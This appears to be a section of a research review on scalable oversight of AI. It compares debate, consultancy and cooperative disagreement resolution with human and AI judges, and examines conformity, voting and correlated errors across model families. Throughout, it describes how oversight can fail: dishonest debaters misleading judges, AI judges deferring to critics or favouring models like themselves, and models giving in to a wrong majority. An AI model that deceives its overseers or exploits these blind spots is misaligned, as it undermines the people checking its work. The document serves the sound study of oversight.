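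Even the judges that gained may have relied too much on the critic. Their scores came within 3 points of the critic's. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to err on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues think that much of the time the judge is probably accepting the critic's view without checking it, even though they told it to verify the solution itself. If so, an overseer should trust the judge's verdicts about as much as the critic's.

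In the original pairings that gained from debate, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as judges who also read the rebuttals, and gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Extra turns do more in the theorems on debate, where each turn narrows the dispute, whereas the models here simply wrote speeches, as in the other experiments in this section. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this looser format. Rebuttals might also be more useful when models learn from debates, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

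### People who already have an opinion

The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* began with no strong opinion about the questions, but real overseers often have one. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, and the 10-point difference between the final scores was significant (p < 0.01). Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

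*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., October 2026) used less familiar subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about scientific and technological developments. For example, one statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. The debater with the false statement had to argue throughout that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the answers of 507 people, who each took part in only one session and chose a statement before and after it. About half began with a false belief about the general subject.

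Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0), with 16 switching to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet average confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73) than with debate (from 58 to 68).

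The p-value of .028 is already corrected for the number of tests. It means that changes this lopsided would occur less than 3% of the time if people were as likely to switch to the false statement as to the true one. The debate group started below 50%, so random changes of mind would have raised its score a little. But if the changes had been random, nine or ten of the 23 would probably have been to the false statement, and only four were.

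This result alone does not establish that people judge better after debate than after consultancy. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and these scores are close enough for chance to explain the difference. The stronger evidence is that the debate group improved and the consultancy group did not, but a p-value of 1.0 from 80 people can't rule out a modest effect of consultancy in either direction. An overseer would also want a much better score than 57.6% on questions with two possible answers.

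Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues think this suggests the benefit carries over to related questions. But the p-value was 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so these people may have been guessing.

People's answers after a debate were more often right when they were highly confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer could act on the confident answers and send the rest for further checks, though only 27.6% of answers were that confident.

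Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = .028). When votes were weighted in proportion to confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028). The voters never spoke to each other. Their verdicts came from other parts of the study, so this is not independent evidence that debate works. Voting amplifies individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. If three people each have a 58% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 62% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, it is right only about 43% of the time.

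Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. After people chatted in small groups for three to ten minutes following a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 1.0).

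### AI judges and juries

The AI judges in the same study answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). Only the gain is significant at the .05 level, but the p-values are so close that neither result deserves much more trust than the other. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so its decline was not specific to debate. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Among the small open models, Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < .01), about what guessing would achieve.

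The researchers wanted AI judges that started out wrong as often as people did, so they instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose slightly with a true belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and fell with a false one, from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one. Other models did better under the same instructions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving overall from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = .022).

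These figures are hard to interpret because the judge had instructions both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave it strong reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Juries of AI judges did not reproduce the human gains. The accuracy of majority votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022). Judges tended to give in to the majority. Under the consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

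Discussion raised the accuracy of juries of seven drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while the accuracy of juries of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1% (p = .13). However, the judges in the mixed juries were also assigned different demographic identities, so it's unclear whether the variety of models produced the gain. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference in any format.

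### Why the experiments disagree

A judge gains less from debate when it can work out more of the answer without one. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own programming debates in place of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. The score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors itself.

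The instructions to the judge had a similar effect. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test of the program. In the cases the researchers looked at, the smaller judge often invented faulty counterexamples and rejected programs that both debaters considered correct. Simpler instructions raised its score after consultancy and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, debate's advantage was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.121).

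A judge can also be too weak to follow the arguments, as Gemma-3-4B may have been. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), ran debates with models of varying strength. The judge's success rose with its own general ability, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still benefited. Kenton and colleagues suggest that AI judges may also do poorly because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, which leaves them unfamiliar with judging debates. The best format may also depend on the judge's strength. Jiang and colleagues found that their cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points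 with the weakest judge and lost to it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge new information and least when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why AI judges gained so much from debates about a hidden story and so little from debates about facts that were probably in their training data.

Faulty answer keys can also distort the results. In an earlier experiment with a programming test called BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges approved 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The transcripts showed that the test was often at fault. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From January 1 to January 10 that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine, so it rejected the series of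 the right length that both debaters produced and the judge approved. An AI-assisted review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. A critic that called such a solution wrong would have helped the judge match a mistaken answer key.

Finally, the experiments differ in what the judge can check, and a judge that can check only a few claims can do worse than one that can check none. In a small experiment in April 2026, two copies of a language model debated questions about invented countries. The debaters had read descriptions of the countries. The judge had not, but it could look up whether the text supported a statement by asking another model. A judge as capable as the debaters sided with the dishonest debater 1.9% of the time with no look-ups, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With twenty look-ups, it made no mistakes in 39 debates. A much smaller judge also did worse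 with a few look-ups than with none.

Some of these errors came from the model that did the looking up. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the model answered "no", which made the honest debater seem unreliable. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then gave it too much weight. The judge did so well without look-ups that the false answers must have been fairly easy to spot, so the effect may be different in harder debates. The judge in this experiment also had to find the crux alone and sometimes checked the wrong claim, whereas in the example of the 1,024 payments the rules of the debate led the judge to the crux.

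## Do AI systems do better by reconciling their disagreements than by arguing fixed sides?

A debater with an assigned side has to keep defending it even after its opponent has refuted it. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the models had to give its intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, while GPT-4o answered 6, which is 3 + 3. GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds and kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method, Disagreement Resolution, lets a model in that position concede. It borrows from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves.

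### How Disagreement Resolution works

Two models first answer separately, each giving a few steps of reasoning. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning and lists every conflict with its own, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it records which side, if either, has the stronger argument. The aim is to find the crux, which in the puzzle is whether 3 × 7 + 3 uses all four numbers.

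Each model then keeps or switches its answer, explains its reasoning again, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. Both models respond at the same time, so they can swap answers and still disagree. The exchange stops when their answers match or after five turns. The judge then reads the final positions and chooses an answer, and may overrule the models even if they agree.

The judge's accuracy depends on how the exchanges end:

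accuracy ≈ (1 − ε₁) × T + (1 − ε₂) × D × q

T is the share of exchanges that end in agreement on the right answer, and D is the share that end in disagreement. ε₁ is the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and ε₂ is the chance that it picks neither answer when the models disagree. If it picks one of the two, q is the chance that it picks the right one. Agreement on a wrong answer adds nothing, because the judge would have to reject the shared answer and find the right one alone.

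Suppose that under Disagreement Resolution, 60 of 100 exchanges end in agreement on the truth, 30 in agreement on an error and 10 in disagreement. A judge that accepts every agreement and settles seven of the ten disputes correctly scores 67%. In a debate, all 100 remain disputes, so the judge's score is about the share of disputes it settles correctly. That share is about one half for a judge that can't follow the arguments. Such a judge does better with Disagreement Resolution as long as the models agree on the truth more often than on an error.

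### What the 62.1% measures

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than 100 subjects. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models had the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

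| Pair of models | Judge alone | Stronger model alone | Separate arguments, no exchange | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Both pairs | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement Resolution was more accurate than debate overall, at 62.1% to 49.2%, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of question set, pair of models and judge. But the judges contributed almost nothing to this result. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 of 619 exchanges ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models came to agree on the correct answer, and in more than a third of cases they settled on a wrong one.

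An overseer who ignored the exchange and always believed the stronger model would have scored 64.6%. That requires knowing which model is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations, while believing the same model every time would have scored about 50%. Voting can't explain this gain, because two models that disagree would tie. The exchange seems to carry some information about which model is right, at least for the GLM–Kimi pair, which averaged about 64% compared with 54% for the other pair.

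How often each model switched answers helps explain the difference between the pairs. Based on the published shares of each kind of move, GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer about 86% of the time, whether its own answer was right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 44% of its right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. Kimi K2 Thinking was more selective, giving up 27% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

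Indiscriminate switching lowered the judges' scores most on HLE. The two judges scored 38.6% and 37.5% after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had tried to resolve their disagreements, but 58.0% and 56.8% when they read arguments the two models had written without any exchange.

The models' stated confidence would have done little to help the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4 was somewhat less confident when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues attribute the successful exchanges to good calibration, meaning that stated confidence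 matches the chance of being right, but a model that was confident about everything would have produced similar scores.

The result is also limited because the experiment set aside questions that both models got wrong, which nobody can do in practice without an answer key. The figures for GPT-4o also suggest that the method depends heavily on its assumption that the participants are honest. A dishonest model that refused to change its position would probably have persuaded GPT-4o most of the time.

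### Cooperating without having to agree

Disagreement Resolution asks models both to cooperate and to work toward one answer. The collaborative format in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) has models cooperate but doesn't require them to agree. Each model adds evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own case and states its confidence. Software checks the models' quotations, and the judge reads the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement.

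Researchers compared debate with more cooperative forms of discussion by having models decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. One task was to check whether a math problem that GPT-4 had composed met a list of requirements. The researchers used the F2 score, which penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as the pair, debate with fixed sides averaged 62.1 over ten runs, discussion aimed at consensus 82.1, and collaboration 83.5. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0.

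Most of collaboration's improvement over competitive debate came from avoiding the harm that debate did. The original version of *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* reported a 19% gain over competitive debate, but collaboration's lead over the better single model here is only 2.6 points. F2 also favors a reviewer that flags answers readily. If half the answers contained errors, a reviewer that flagged all of them would score 83.3. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaboration led GPT-4o-mini by 1.4 points in a single run. Collaboration between GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4 on F2, below GPT-4o-mini alone.

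The transcripts show how the other formats went wrong. Debaters misread the requirements in their own favor and made overconfident claims. Models that sought consensus often repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, and a strong model paired with a weak one gave up correct judgments to reach agreement. When the two initially disagreed, their final answer depended little on which of them was right.

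Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that competition alone can't guarantee an improvement, because debaters whose only objective is to win may send messages that contain no information about the truth. This is a worst case, and they accept that debate has helped judges in other experiments. Their proof that collaboration does at least as well assumes that the collaborators' objective is to inform the judge, which an overseer can't take for granted. The experiments don't test supervision by a weaker judge either, because the judge was the same model as one of the debaters. Debate's score also depended heavily on the choice of judge, rising from 62.1 to 71.0 when Llama judged instead of GPT-4o-mini.

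### Why groups agree on errors

A model may change its answer because it has read a better argument or merely because others disagree with it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tests the second cause using factual questions that take two steps, such as naming the country that contains a certain person's birth city. Each model first answered correctly alone. Three scripted participants then all stated the same wrong answer without arguing for it, and the model answered again.

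Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a rate of about 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, who also faced a unanimous wrong majority. A single dissenting participant moved the models in at most 10% of cases. Gemma gave in to three participants more often than to five, so larger majorities were not always more persuasive.

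Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8% when Ni and Zou replaced its earlier answer with the words "answer submitted". The rate also rose for Gemma and the larger Qwen model, but fell to 71% for Llama. How firmly a model appears to hold a view may therefore depend on whether the software running the discussion shows the model its earlier answers.

Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal states at the moment they gave in, looking for the intermediate step, such as the birth city, which nobody had mentioned. In three of the four models, they could still detect the city that led to the right answer, even as the model stated the wrong country. In Llama, they could barely detect it unless they hid the model's earlier answer. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the signal for the city sometimes restored the right answer.

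This suggests that some of the agreement was superficial, although Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a city internally without believing it is the answer. An overseer also can't just count these internal signals instead of votes, because in the first round of a freer discussion among copies of each model, the signals were no more accurate than the stated answers.

Groups of AI agents can also converge when there is no correct answer. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) is the preprint of a *Science Advances* study that Öz (2026) reported on in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The researchers randomly assigned each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds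 and were not told to agree.

For almost every model, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the formula

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority barely grows. With a β of 3.75, a value that matches the behavior of GPT-4 Turbo, it does so about 82% of the time, and a small accidental lead soon becomes unanimity.

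The agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew. Groups stopped reaching full agreement at an estimated 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. These are older models, and following the majority does no harm when both options are equally good. But the experiment shows that a thousand matching answers can come from a random imbalance at the start, so an overseer can't treat the size of a consensus as a measure of the evidence behind it.

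Small trials also do not always predict what a larger group will do. City St George's, a university in London, described a 2026 study in which Llama agents tried to agree on one of two words. Individually, the agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

Repetition can make a consensus look better supported than it is. If five models state their answers in each of three rounds, the transcript contains fifteen statements but perhaps only five separate attempts at the question. Telling models to resist agreement may not help much. When Jiang and colleagues told one model in each pair to put truth before agreement, the number of right answers on GPQA changed by at most one out of 126.

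### Does voting explain the gains?

Many discussion formats end with a vote, so a group may beat a single model only because several models answered. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by counting the votes of five copies of a model before and after discussion. Averaged over seven tests, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, a vote without discussion scored 76.9%, and a vote after two rounds of discussion scored 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.3%. Both models scored lower after five rounds than after two.

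Choi and colleagues found that voting did better than discussion on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found discussion much better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.0% with a vote alone and 76.0% after two rounds of discussion. Discussion did slightly better on some other tests, including medical questions.

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each copy has an urn of colored balls. Each color stands for a possible answer, and its share of the balls represents how strongly the copy believes that answer. Whenever a copy sees another copy's answer, it adds a ball of that color. If the copies start with the same mix, the new balls arrive on average in the same proportions as the old ones. Individual discussions may drift toward or away from the truth, but the average belief in the right answer doesn't change, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

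Majority voting can make a group more accurate than its members. If five independent copies each answer a two-way question correctly 60% of the time, their majority is correct about 68% of the time. But if discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time, because five identical votes provide no more information than one. Discussion can therefore lower a group's accuracy without making any individual copy less accurate.

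The urn model's weakness is that it counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so it cannot represent GPT-4o detecting that 3 × 7 + 3 leaves out a seven. Yet in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. The copies were reaching right answers and then switching to wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer as soon as it was right, the accuracy of the vote after five rounds reached 82.9%. The AI models in these tests were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the main comparison used identical copies, which are less able to improve one another's answers.

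Other theorists have looked for conditions under which discussion does help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn model with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that specifies when discussion beats a majority vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the models' average belief will move toward the truth if they give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers are more often right. The exchanges that Jiang and colleagues studied barely met the second condition, because GLM-4.6 was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to give more accurate criticism of what they read can also move average belief toward the truth.

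Sometimes neither discussion nor voting adds much. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. When three models criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, no debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best debate used copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy without debate. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. The best three-model vote scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Debate may help little when judges already have the answer and only need to compare another answer with it.

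The error-detection experiments of Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence here that an exchange between models can beat a vote. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama answered repeatedly to give voting more computation, its F2 score leveled off at about 82 after 28 answers. A single run of collaboration between them reached 86.3 with less computation. These exchanges were between two different models, and the judge saw their disagreements, whereas Choi and colleagues mostly counted the votes of identical copies that had already read one another's answers.

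## Does training on different data make AI systems independent checks?

A second AI system can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Proponents of debate hope that training systems on different data will give them different blind spots. How much this would help depends on how often the systems would still make the same mistakes.

Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of the questions and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose that on each question there is a 77% chance that all three share one outcome, all right or all wrong, and that their outcomes are otherwise independent. Each system is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only about 82.2% of the time (0.77 × 80% + 0.23 × 89.6%).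 Adding two systems to the first then improves accuracy by about 2 percentage points instead of almost 10.

The error correlation between any two systems in this example is 0.77. To calculate it, researchers score each system 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two systems' scores. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one system is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and a correlation of 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same questions.

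Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. When three systems give the same answer, it is wrong about 1.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 17.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.77. An overseer who investigates only disagreements would miss these errors.

For larger panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts correlation into a number of independent votes. The formula, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also uses, is

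effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. The three systems above amount to about 1.2 votes. Nine AI judges from seven model families came to between 2.0 and 2.5, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, chance alone will make them both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A fair measure of similarity has to subtract this chance agreement. If the actual figure is 91%, it is halfway between 82% and 100%, so the similarity score is 0.5.

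Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score into a measure called CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer doesn't count as the opposite of one that is 49% sure. They applied CAPA to 130 models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

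They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

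Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did accurate models from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

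Random choice is a weak baseline, because the wrong options in an exam are rarely equally tempting. Faulty answer keys may also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often to accurate models. But if a tempting wrong answer misleads every model, the overseer still gets no warning.

Kim and colleagues simulated how such overlap could affect hiring. Each of 20 imaginary firms picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any firm. In the simulation, around 20% received none.

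Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made mistakes independently and each was right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

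Voting cannot produce a correct answer that none of the models gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all of them failed at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs would suggest. When the same science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered almost every question correctly, probably because some of the 67 will guess right. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel look more diverse than it would be in open-ended work.

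The 0.77 in the opening example comes from a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research that Spiro cites.

However, an error in this study is the gap between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects the models' shared uncertainty, and the figure is not the chance that they share a misconception. The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

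### Are newer models more alike?

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested 18 models released by 11 developers between 2024 and 2026. Each model ranked the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. The study compared the models' top choices with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. With 14 choices each from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, made by rival companies, had almost 9.

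Some overlap arises because readers and models all tend to choose sentences of similar length from similar places in a document. Once this overlap is removed, agreement between two readers was 0.040, meaning that they shared an extra 4% of their choices. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. It reached 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, about twice the agreement between two separate runs of GPT-4o.

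There is no right answer to which sentence matters most, so agreement between models here measures shared taste rather than shared error. This agreement also rose with model size, but the researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of release date. Newer models agreed more with readers too, but that agreement stopped rising once it roughly matched the agreement among readers, while agreement between models kept rising.

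### Why different models are wrong together

The most obvious possible cause of shared errors is shared training text. In *Introducing talkie*, which announces a model trained on text from before 1931, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that modern models all learned from the web, directly or through other models' output. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four families on questions about 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well but misjudged the same general features, and the study attributes these shared errors to the web text they have in common. It included no model trained without such text, so other similarities between the models could also be responsible.

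The web contains people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were overconfident and underconfident on much the same subjects as the three models, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation is based on only five subject categories and could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

Models also learn from one another. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers (called distillation) or use the older model to grade the new one's work. Either way, the new model can pick up habits that weren't in its original training text. Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern influences out of Talkie, but they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to write practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

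Similar later training may make models more alike even without a shared teacher model. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings may teach models the same habits of confidence.

Models also become more alike as they converge on true answers. This similarity is welcome, and measures that correct for accuracy remove most of it. But the questions that good models still get wrong tend to be hard, and two systems that share nothing can both get a hard question wrong. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each of two systems gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Each system is then wrong on 30% of questions overall. If neither influences the other, both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which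 averages to 13%. If all questions were equally difficult, the figure would be 9%. The difference in difficulty alone therefore produces an error correlation of about 0.19.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent. Ghanem also cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Question difficulty is probably not the main reason for the trend among language models, though, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

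These causes are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, an ancestor model, later training, software tools, methods of checking, and what they check against, such as a written specification. Buying the second system from a different company changes the later training and perhaps the ancestor model, but the two companies have usually trained on much of the same public data.

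### What a different model family adds

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tested four models from three families on 300 claims, giving them all the same evidence. The models had to say whether each claim was supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or impossible to decide. The two most similar models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, came from different companies. They scored 0.78 for similarity on the simpler, chance-corrected measure that CAPA builds on, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Two Qwen models of different sizes scored only 0.52.

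One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma answered that the evidence was insufficient. Their answer is easy to defend because the instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. Part of the 0.78 may therefore come from two models following the same instructions strictly, and a different prompt might have lowered it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families does not make errors independent when all the judges receive the same prompt.

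Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the least in common with the smaller Qwen, at 0.28. Nemotron was also the least accurate of the four, getting 99 claims right while the others got 156 to 186.

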